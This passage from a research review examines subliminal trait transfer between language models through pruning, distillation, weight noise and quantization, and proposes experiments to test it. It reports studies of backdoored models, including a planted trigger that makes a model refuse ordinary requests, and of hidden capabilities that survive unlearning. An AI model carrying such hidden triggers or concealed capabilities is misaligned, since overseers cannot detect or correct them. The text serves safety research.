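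Using a vector to steer Qwen or OLMo toward a trait generally made the model better at predicting numbers from a copy of itself with that trait. But steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Two versions of OLMo 3, Instruct and Think, have a common base but different later training. Each version's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though not as much as they helped it predict its own. The researchers did not train either version on the other's outputs, so this is indirect evidence that related models remain compatible after some separate training.

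The account may also explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. In Qwen, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model name those animals, and students did not pick up preferences for them. Students can learn even a random vector from a teacher's numbers, but it gives them no recognizable trait because it has no particular meaning in the model.

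#### Where the account falls short

The steering-vector account works less well for skills, because students can evidently learn more from unrelated data than one vector can express. *Beyond Owls* reports that the best single vector found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, below the best subliminal student's 59.8%. A single vector could match another student at predicting the outputs of a small random network, but it did much worse on inputs between the training values.

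Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, how well a teacher's vector steered the untrained model did not help predict transfer after they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. This does not refute the account, since a strong preference and an effective vector usually go together. The account also does not readily explain the weak transfer between unrelated models. Perhaps different models learn a few of the same associations between numbers and words from human text.

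#### Ordinary text

Preferences can pass between model families more easily when the student trains on prose. Tang and colleagues cite two teams, Draganov and colleagues and Aden-Ali and colleagues, that found such transfer even after filtering the text. After a filter has removed the obvious words, prose can still carry a preference in its choice of topics, comparisons and tone. Any model that understands the language can learn from those clues. On the steering-vector account, some of the vector's meaningful effects survive the filter, so the transfer would not count as subliminal by the strict definition.

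### What the account implies for a pruned student

Blank and colleagues did not study pruning, so this is an inference. If their account is right, a pruned student will pick up a hidden preference from its parent only if one direction in the student's hidden channels still has two effects. It must change the student's numbers roughly as the parent's vector changes the parent's numbers, and it must make the student name the animal.

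Width pruning removes part of the vector. If the vector is spread evenly over the channels, the cosine between the full vector and the part that survives is

√(channels kept / original channels).

The width-pruned Llama student keeps 3,072 of 4,096 channels. If a vector is spread evenly across the channels, the part that survives pruning has a cosine similarity of √0.75, or 0.87, with the full vector. Llama 3.2 1B has half as many channels as its parent, so the figure is 0.71 if Meta copied them all from the parent. Both surviving parts would point in much the same direction as the full vector. However, real vectors may not be spread evenly, and pruning keeps the channels that score highest on sample text, which may not be the ones that matter for the trait.

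Depth pruning keeps all the channels but removes some of the layers that respond to them. The depth-pruned Llama student lost layers 16 to 31. If some of those layers turned the vector into a preference for cats, or into a change in the numbers, the remaining layers would have to learn to do this during recovery.

In the parent model, one internal direction controls outputs about both animals and numbers. Recovery distillation trains the student to match its teacher's outputs on both subjects, but it doesn't require the student to keep that shared direction. The main reason to expect the student to keep it is that the student's weights were copied from the parent, and the direction's link to both subjects could weaken as retraining changes those weights. If so, a student with brief recovery, such as NVIDIA's Llama models, should pick up hidden preferences from its parent more easily than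 Meta's 1B model, which kept fewer channels and probably had far longer retraining.

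## What happens to traits when inherited weights are noised or compressed

A pruned student's resemblance to its parent probably weakens by degrees, so it would help to know what happens when copied weights are damaged by a measured amount. Several researchers have kept every layer and neuron in place but shrunk the weights, added random noise to them or stored them less precisely. None of them was studying pruning, but their results show how traits and abilities respond to this damage.

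### A capability hidden in copied weights

The experiment most like a pruning pipeline comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing that a model can keep a capability in its weights without displaying it. They trained a language model of about 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages.

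Afterwards the two models behaved almost identically. But when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and learned from the same English-only teacher did not have this advantage.

The teacher had never seen Korean, so the advantage must have come from the student's starting weights. That advantage survived a full pass through the pretraining data, about 2 billion tokens. Relative to pretraining, that is longer than any recovery run described so far, including Meta's. If a parent once had a trait that later training removed from the teacher, recovery distillation may stop a pruned student from showing the trait without removing what produced it. However, the bilingual student inherited a full set of weights, and a pruned student would inherit fewer.

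### Shrinking the weights before distillation

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove such hidden capabilities. They fine-tuned a model to suppress the capability, damaged a copy of the suppressed model, and trained the damaged copy to match the undamaged one. They damaged each weight matrix W using the formula

W′ = (1 − α) · W + α · β · N

N is a matrix of random numbers like those used to initialize a new model. α controls how much of the old matrix is removed, and β controls the size of the noise. In the main experiments, α ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 and β was 0.1. If a weight is 0.05, its random number is 0.03 and α is 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0218. Nearly all of that comes from the old weight, so the method mostly shrinks the weights. Changing β made much less difference than changing α.

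Distillation continued until the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the material it was meant to keep, or had trained on all the pretraining data once. At an α of 0.6, recovery took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language models and about 20% in a second experiment, where a 300-million-parameter model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

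To find out how easily the capability came back, the researchers trained each student on the forgotten material for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates and kept the best result. They scored resistance to relearning as

(P − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where P is the student's performance on the forgotten material after this training. P_suppressed is the same figure for a model with suppression alone, and P_filtered is the figure for a model that never saw the material. A score of 0 means that the capability returns as easily as if nobody had damaged the weights, and 1 means that the student has no head start.

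For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on recovery. An α of 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 slowed it further. For arithmetic, the gains became meaningful only from about 0.55. According to the discussion under the researchers' online post, a score of 0.5 took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. The strongest setting matched the model that had never seen the material, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train from scratch. A latent capability therefore fades gradually as less of the original weights remains, and removing it takes a great deal of damage and retraining.

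The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, with β set to 0. There was no noise at all in these runs, so every weight was simply multiplied by 1 − α. They distilled each copy on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many as Google had used for pretraining:

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

A score of 25 is no better than guessing, even though the shrunken copy had lost no information. Dividing every weight by 0.4 would have restored the original exactly. A student can therefore keep all the information in its parent's weights and still be unable to use it after hundreds of millions of tokens of training. This is another reason not to judge a student's relationship to its parent by the share of weights it inherited.

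### Surviving weights or hidden signals

Cloud and colleagues warn that distilling away an unwanted property might fail when the teacher and student share a similar base model. A teacher whose capability has been suppressed still has it in its weights, and a student with similar weights may move back toward the teacher's as it learns to match the teacher's outputs. That would rebuild the capability even if the outputs never display it.

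The warning applies to a damaged copy of the teacher, but not to a student with random starting weights. Lightly damaged copies relearned the capability easily, which fits the warning. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the capability was still present in the surviving weights. The experiment with the English-only teacher shows that surviving weights can be enough. To find out whether hidden signals add anything, one could distil the same damaged copy from the suppressed teacher and from a teacher that never had the capability, then compare how fast the two students relearn it.

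A teacher can also pass on a capability that has been suppressed in it. In a test on simple children's stories, the researchers suppressed a teacher's ability to write about trees and distilled the teacher into a small student, which still relearned the ability easily. They note that a teacher's probabilities may pass on a capability the teacher no longer displays, as with "owl" in the filtered text.

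### Noise that teacher and student share

Damaging the weights can also make subliminal transfer stronger. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added noise to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B before running a version of the owl experiment. They changed each matrix to

W′ = W + σ · s · ε

where s is the standard deviation of the weights in the matrix and ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, drawn separately for each weight. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the most noise at which the models could still follow instructions. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone.

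With the noise, students shifted toward the teacher's animal 1.9 times as far in Gemma and 1.3 times as far in Llama. These figures come from the full paper; the abstract on the conference website gives 2.7 and 1.8. The noise by itself barely changed which animals the models preferred.

Hadley and Gultepe take this as evidence that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the weights. If a model with a preference for cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, noise should blur that learned association and weaken transfer. If the link is accidental, noise creates more accidental links for the student to learn from. They acknowledge that the experiment does not prove this. Noise might also make a model easier to change with any kind of fine-tuning.

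More damage does not always mean less transfer. Hadley and Gultepe used the same noised copy as both teacher and student, so the two still had identical starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies to them as well as it does to the undamaged pair. Pruning usually damages only the student. Imitating that would require giving the teacher and student different noise, which Hadley and Gultepe did not try. When Chauhan and Shah made the starting weights of two digit classifiers differ in this way, transfer declined steadily.

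The result is more relevant when the teacher and student are copies of the same pruned model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B and trains a second copy on the first copy's outputs. Both copies are missing the same parts, so there is no reason to expect pruning to block transfer between them. Hadley and Gultepe call shared initialization a requirement, but Tang and colleagues have since found that transfer still occurs without it, though it is weaker.

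Hadley and Gultepe also found that the steering-vector account fits some teachers better than others. When they gave a teacher its preference by adding a vector at one layer, the student learned to add nearly the same vector at the same layer. When they used a system prompt, the student's internal changes did not resemble the vector for that animal. Training a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers did not reliably transfer the preference either. A prompt alters the activity of every layer, so a depth-pruned student may be unable to reproduce part of the prompt's effect. The vector's effect could also be hard to reproduce. Hadley and Gultepe added the vector at layer 21 in Llama, which NVIDIA removed from its depth-pruned student, so that student would have to learn to add it at another layer.

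### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, which the quantizer sets separately for each small group of weights. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) studied how quantization affects a preference that a student has already acquired. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 number lists from a teacher prompted to love pandas, and two controls on neutral lists. They then quantized the models and measured the probability that each would name the panda as its favourite animal.

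They define the preference's net strength as the gap between a student and the average control, divided by the same gap at 16 bits. HQQ and NF4 are two common quantization methods:

| Version | Controls | Two students | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1, 1 |
| 8-bit, HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 |

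At 4 bits, one method strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it, although their rounding errors differed in size by at most 4%. The difference came from how the errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, without changing their sizes, the net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 across four shuffles. Random noise of the same size lowered the panda rate in all three trials, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

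#### Why the surviving change can mislead

Both methods preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction. That change is tiny, averaging about 0.00007 per weight across the model's roughly 6.5 billion weights outside the embeddings. If a group of weights runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the 16 values available after quantization are about 0.007 apart, roughly a hundred times the average change. Most weights then round to the same value with or without the fine-tuning, while about one in a hundred moves a full step to the next value. Quantization therefore preserves the average change, which is what the 99% measures, but the individual changes differ greatly from the originals, so the behaviour could still shift.

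Rounding can also undo a small change. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning often moves weights so little that 4-bit rounding returns them to their old values and brings back the forgotten knowledge. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026), versions of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned news text scored 0 for reciting it, but between 26 and 31 after 4-bit rounding. Like the bilingual model, they had kept something in their weights that they no longer displayed. The score rose by at most 1.34 when the training procedure had kept small updates from being lost to 16-bit rounding.

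#### Hidden and open preferences

Masud and Shefa also trained students on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, stopping when the panda rate reached about 51%. Across the same quantizers, these students' net strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.19, while the subliminal students' ranged from 0.27 to 1.40. A preference learned through unrelated data may therefore be more fragile than one learned openly. But the students trained on panda text took 9 training steps and the subliminal students took 342, so the difference may come from how much the weights changed.

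A model's uncertainty about its answer probably matters too. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) describes small models that had memorised planted strings. In one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, one quantizer changed 78% of the tokens needed to recall the strings, but none where the model was almost certain of the next token. A panda rate of 55% leaves much more room for change than near-certainty does. Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the openly trained students were just as uncertain and hardly changed.

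In another test, Masud and Shefa rounded only the output matrix, to 3 bits. The students' panda rate fell to 41–42%, while the controls stayed near 17%. Fine-tuning had never changed that matrix, so the preference was stored elsewhere, but it could affect the model's answers only through the matrix. Width pruning removes whole columns from the output matrix, so it could weaken a preference in the same way even if the layers below still encoded it.

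### From altered weights to missing units

Structured pruning is a much larger disturbance than the noise that Hadley and Gultepe added. One can compare them by treating each deleted weight as if pruning had set it to zero, and assuming that deleted weights are of average size. The cosine in the last column is 1 when the new matrix keeps the old one's proportions exactly:

| Change to a weight matrix | Size of change relative to the matrix | Cosine with the original |
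|---|---|---|
| Noise in Gemma, σ = 0.10 | 10% | 0.995 |
| Noise in Llama, σ = 0.15 | 15% | 0.989 |
| Shrinkage with α = 0.6 and β = 0 | 60% | 1 |
| Width pruning, feed-forward matrix of the 4B Llama student | 72% | 0.69 |

The noised and 4-bit models worked without repair. A heavily pruned model usually does not, and it needs recovery distillation, which the noise and quantization experiments did not include. That stage could restore, weaken or rearrange whatever survived pruning. The experiments do suggest that the choice of units to remove could affect a trait as much as the number removed, so two students of the same size from the same parent might differ in that trait.

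The unlearning experiment included distillation after the damage, and its largest changes were about as big as those from pruning. But shrinkage weakens everything in the same proportion, whereas pruning keeps some units whole and deletes others. In the discussion of their post, one of the researchers noted that factual recall often depends on a few specific parts of a model, while something as general as deception probably involves many. If so, pruning might delete a narrow capability completely or leave it untouched, while a broad trait would be more likely to survive in part. The researchers also suggested in a comment that distillation could start from a noised version of a smaller model, which would be closer to a pruning pipeline, but their experiments used only students the same size as the teacher.

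## Comparing the pipelines, and an experiment that would test them

The pipelines differ in when a trait could reach the student and in how much the trait could change in later training. In the table, "weights kept" is the largest share of the parent's feed-forward weights that pruning could have copied, given the layers, channels and neurons it removed.

| Student | Parent when cut | Weights kept | Tokens trained afterwards | Teacher during recovery | Labels | Source of post-training data |
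|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B and 4B | Pretrained | 44% and 19% | 94 billion each | Nemotron-4 15B, parent of the 8B model | Soft | NVIDIA instruction data (4B) |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | Pretrained, then corrected | 48% (width) or 50% (depth) | 94 billion | Parent | Soft | Partly Nemotron-340B |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Pretrained, then corrected | 64% | 380 billion | Parent | Soft | Partly Nemotron-340B |
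| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Undisclosed | At most 38% and 14% | Up to 9 trillion | Parent and Llama 3.1 70B | Soft, for an undisclosed share of the text | Undisclosed; reportedly Llama 3.1 405B |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Probably pretrained | 63% | Undisclosed | Parent | Soft | Much the same data as its parent's |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Mini | Pretrained | 14% | Undisclosed; about 330 billion or fewer | Parent (Base-half) and Base | Undisclosed | Partly other models, unnamed |
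| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Aligned | At most 67% | About 136 billion | Parent | Soft | Mainly DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, for the parent |

### Which routes are open in each family

A trait that the parent had before pruning can reach a Minitron model by all three routes. The copied weights can carry it, and recovery distillation can then pass it on both openly and subliminally. Post-training on text from Nemotron-340B could also add traits to the Llama and Mistral students, probably openly rather than subliminally, because Nemotron-340B shares no starting weights with them.

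Hidden traits could reach Bielik-Minitron-7B by the same three routes during pruning and recovery. In post-training, it learned from much the same data as its parent, and that data could give both models a trait that neither had before.

For Llama 3.2, the copied weights could contain effects of alignment only if Meta pruned an aligned parent, and Meta has not disclosed whether it did. Both teachers could pass on traits openly during retraining, but a subliminal signal is more likely to have come from the 8B model, because the students' weights were copied from it. Meta has not disclosed how long the retraining lasted. Post-training could then have added traits from whichever model wrote its data.

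Mi:dm 2.0 Mini could inherit a trait through two successive rounds of pruning, and both of its teachers are models it descends from. KT does not say whether Mini trained on the teachers' output probabilities or only on text sampled from them. Training only on sampled text would have blocked some of the ways a trait could pass from the teachers to Mini.

Nemotron Nano 9B v2 is the only model in the table whose copied weights certainly carried the effects of alignment. Hidden traits could have reached it by all three routes during its main recovery training. They could have reached it again by the two routes that use the teacher's outputs, during the short distillation after its own preference training.

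### The main contrasts

Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B and Llama 3.2 3B have the same parent and may have started with similar shares of its weights. NVIDIA trained its 4B model on about 21 tokens per parameter, while Meta trained the 3B model on up to 2,800 and the 1B model on up to 7,300. At the batch size that Sreenivas and colleagues report, NVIDIA's 94 billion tokens amount to about 10,000 weight updates.

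Long retraining gives the student's weights more time to move away from the parent's, which should weaken subliminal transfer. But if the parent provides the soft labels, the student also has more time to learn any preference visible in the parent's probabilities. A Llama 3.2 model could therefore share a preference with its parent and still respond poorly to hidden signals from it.

Whether the parent was aligned before pruning matters for traits that come from alignment, such as refusing harmless requests. To test whether copied weights alone can pass on such a trait, a developer could prune an aligned parent and use its pretrained version as the teacher. If the student refused harmless requests more often than one pruned from the pretrained parent, the difference would have come from the copied weights.

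KT's two teachers are related, because Base-half learned from Base, so they probably share many traits and reinforce each other. Meta's two teachers aren't related in this way, so each is more likely to dilute the other's traits.

### The nearest existing tests

No published experiment appears to have tested subliminal learning directly in a pruned student. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) came close by showing that a hidden triggered behaviour can pass from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B through soft labels. The researchers chose the pair for its matching vocabulary and did not test whether the models' common origin mattered.

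In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, which Meta pruned from the same larger model. They gave the 3B model a backdoor that made it refuse ordinary requests only when the prompt contained a trigger, a meaningless two-letter string. They then trained all the weights of the 1B model on the 3B model's answers and probabilities for 3,000 prompts. When none of these prompts contained the trigger, the 1B model refused no more often on the trigger than on similar strings.

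This is only weak evidence against subliminal transfer between related models, because a backdoored teacher behaves almost normally without the trigger. Its outputs may have contained little trace of the backdoor.

In the same study, the 1B student learned the backdoor when 150 of the prompts ended with the trigger. Its refusal rate was 91 percentage points higher on the trigger than on similar strings. A control student with no teacher, trained on human-written answers and the fixed refusal, reached almost the same difference, 89 points. Without that control, the backdoor would have seemed to come from the teacher.

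In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from larger teachers, though nothing in the study indicates that the students were made by pruning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on science questions from ARC-Challenge, then trained Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 number lists that the larger model generated. The student scored 56.3% on new questions, compared with 47.4% for a student of an ordinary teacher. On GPQA, a harder science test, the difference was only 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Most of the results come from single training runs. The ARC result needs repeating, because Blank and colleagues found no such transfer of an animal preference between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

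Mansurov and colleagues also found that the type of label matters when students are trained on backdoored teachers' responses to ordinary instructions. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 31% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 1.3% for those trained on sampled answers and 2.2% for untrained models. An experiment that used only sampled text could therefore miss a trait that recovery distillation would pass on.

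### Five students

In a direct test, the parent should acquire its trait after pruning, so that the copied weights cannot contain it. The test must also separate two things that a recovered student has at once, weights copied from the parent and outputs similar to the parent's. Five students would make this possible:

| Student | Starting weights | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | All of the parent's | None |
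| Recovered | Pruned from the parent | Distillation from the parent |
| Unrecovered | The same pruned weights | None |
| Matched | Random, in the shape of the pruned model | Distillation from the parent until its outputs are as close as the recovered student's |
| Unrelated | A separately trained model's | None |

The researchers would prepare all five before fine-tuning a copy of the parent, the teacher, to prefer owls. The teacher would then write number lists, and the researchers would discard any that broke the required format. Each student would train on the same remaining lists and then answer questions about its favourite animal. It would be best to fine-tune the teacher lightly, because Chauhan and Shah found that transfer between digit classifiers weakened as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights.

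Each student also needs a control, a second copy of the student that trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. That teacher should be another copy of the parent, with the same amount of fine-tuning but on text that does not mention animals. The measure of transfer is the student's probability of naming an owl minus the control's.

The experiment should cover several animals. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, an online post, points out that fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers to open questions, and that researchers may be tempted to report only the traits that transferred. A confusion matrix helps with both problems. It has a row for each animal a teacher preferred and a column for each animal the students might name. Subliminal transfer raises the entries where the two animals match, while a general drift toward owls raises the whole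 owl column.

The experiment would need 5 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 375 short training runs, covering five students, five teachers (one for each of four animals and one without a trait), three learning rates and five random seeds. It tries several learning rates because the best one may differ between students. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng reports that the best learning rate depends strongly on the LoRA rank. The researchers should choose each student's settings on one set of animals and test them on another. Otherwise, the student whose settings happened to suit the test animals best would appear to be the best learner.

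#### Making the matched student comparable

The matched student would be the hardest to prepare, because a model with random starting weights takes much longer to come close to its teacher than a pruned one. The researchers could save both students at many points during distillation, then compare an early version of the recovered student with a much later version of the matched one. Using a small parent, such as Pythia-410M, would reduce the compute needed.

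The experiment should measure how closely the student matches its parent on number lists as well as ordinary text. A student that matches its parent on web pages may still differ from it on numbers, and training on the lists would then partly correct that difference. Models with equal average losses can also make different errors. Measuring internal similarity is no substitute for the experiment. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether common ancestry explained a shared internal arrangement across small language models. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher ranked above both Llama 3.2 models on that measure, so it would not have identified the Llama models as the pruned pair.

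#### Checking that each student can learn

A student may fail to pick up a trait because it learns poorly from any number lists, as some versions of Pythia did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could check for this by giving one copy of each student the owl preference, having that copy write number lists, and training a second copy on them. If the recovered student learned from its own copy but not from the parent, the cause would probably be a mismatch between student and parent. If it could not learn even from its own copy, its failure to learn from the parent would be little evidence about the role of inherited weights.

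#### Adding soft labels

A second version of the experiment should train the students on the teacher's probabilities for the same lists, which would be closer to recovery distillation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes full probabilities as a richer channel for subliminal transfer than sampled text. To keep the test subliminal, the researchers would have to remove every token except digits, spaces and punctuation from both models' outputs before computing the loss, so that the student receives no direct signal about "owl" or any other word. The unrelated student would need the same number tokens as the teacher.

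### What the results would mean

The most important comparison is between the recovered and matched students. They have the same shape and similar outputs, but only the recovered student inherited weights from the parent.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The full copy does not pick up the trait | The set-up does not work, so the other students' failures show little |
| The unrelated student gains about as much as the full copy | The lists probably contain clues that any model can learn from |
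| The recovered and matched students gain equally, and more than the unrelated one | Similar outputs are enough, and inherited weights mainly make them cheaper to reach |
| The recovered student gains more than the matched one | Inherited weights help beyond making the outputs similar |
| The recovered student gains nothing from the parent but learns from its own copy | Pruning or recovery has broken the subliminal route |
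| The unrecovered student gains more than the unrelated one | Inherited weights can help even when the outputs differ greatly |

Suppose the full copy gains 40 percentage points, the recovered student 12, the matched student 3 and the unrelated student 1. The 9-point gap between the recovered and matched students would be the best estimate of how much inherited weights contribute. The matched student's 2-point lead over the unrelated student would suggest that behavioural matching has a small effect, though differences in the two models' shape and earlier training could also explain it.

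If the unrecovered student didn't pick up the teacher's trait, the result would be hard to interpret. Right after pruning, its outputs differ so much from the teacher's that training on number lists might mostly repair the damage. If the recovered student did pick up the trait, recovery would seem necessary, but only the matched student could show whether having outputs similar to the teacher's is enough.

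Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account implies that the matched student should do little better than an unrelated model, because matching the parent's outputs does not by itself give a student the internal direction that links numbers to animals. But Cloud and colleagues found that behavioural matching restored part of the transfer in digit classifiers, even in students with different architectures. If the same happens in language models, the matched student should do noticeably better than an unrelated one.

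Researchers could add a sixth student with random hidden layers but the parent's input and output matrices, distilled until it matches its teacher as closely as the other students do. This would require a depth-pruned design, in which the student keeps all the parent's channels. If this student performed as well as the recovered student, the inherited input and output matrices would probably explain much of the benefit. That would fit the results of Brockers and colleagues, who found that sharing the output heads mattered more than sharing the hidden layers in digit classifiers.

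### A cheaper version with released models

Researchers could skip pruning and recovery by using already released models. They would give Llama 3.1 8B a trait, then train Llama 3.2 3B and both versions of Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B on number lists it generates. For comparison, they would train the original Llama 3.1 8B and an unrelated model on the same lists. The pruned models share Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary, so researchers could also train them on soft labels. They should use base models throughout, because the chat versions learned from other models in post-training.

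The experiment has to start with the full copy, because subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 is unreliable even between identical copies. It should then use only animals whose preference passes to that copy.

If a pruned student then gained more than its control, that would be direct evidence that a model with some of its parent's weights can learn from it subliminally. But the released models include no matched student, so researchers could not tell whether the inherited weights or the similar outputs were responsible. They could make an unrecovered student with little compute by pruning Llama 3.1 8B themselves, but a matched student would still need long distillation from random weights.

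Llama 3.1 70B would be a partial substitute, because Meta used it to teach Llama 3.2 3B but took no weights from it. If researchers gave the 8B and 70B models the same trait and the 3B model picked up more of it from the 8B model's numbers, inherited weights would be one plausible reason. But the 3B model's outputs may also be closer to the 8B model's, and the 70B model may be worse at passing on hidden traits. A failure to pass the trait to the 3B model would therefore mean little unless the 70B model's numbers could pass it to a copy of the 70B model.

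Comparing NVIDIA's students with Meta's would give a rough idea of whether long retraining weakens transfer. If the Minitron students learned the trait and Llama 3.2 3B did not, the trillions of extra tokens used to retrain the Llama model would be an obvious possible explanation. But the models also differ in shape, training data and teachers, and Meta's use of one matrix for both input and output could matter too. NVIDIA's students would also be slightly further from the released Llama 3.1 8B than their name suggests, because NVIDIA cut them from its own corrected version of that model.
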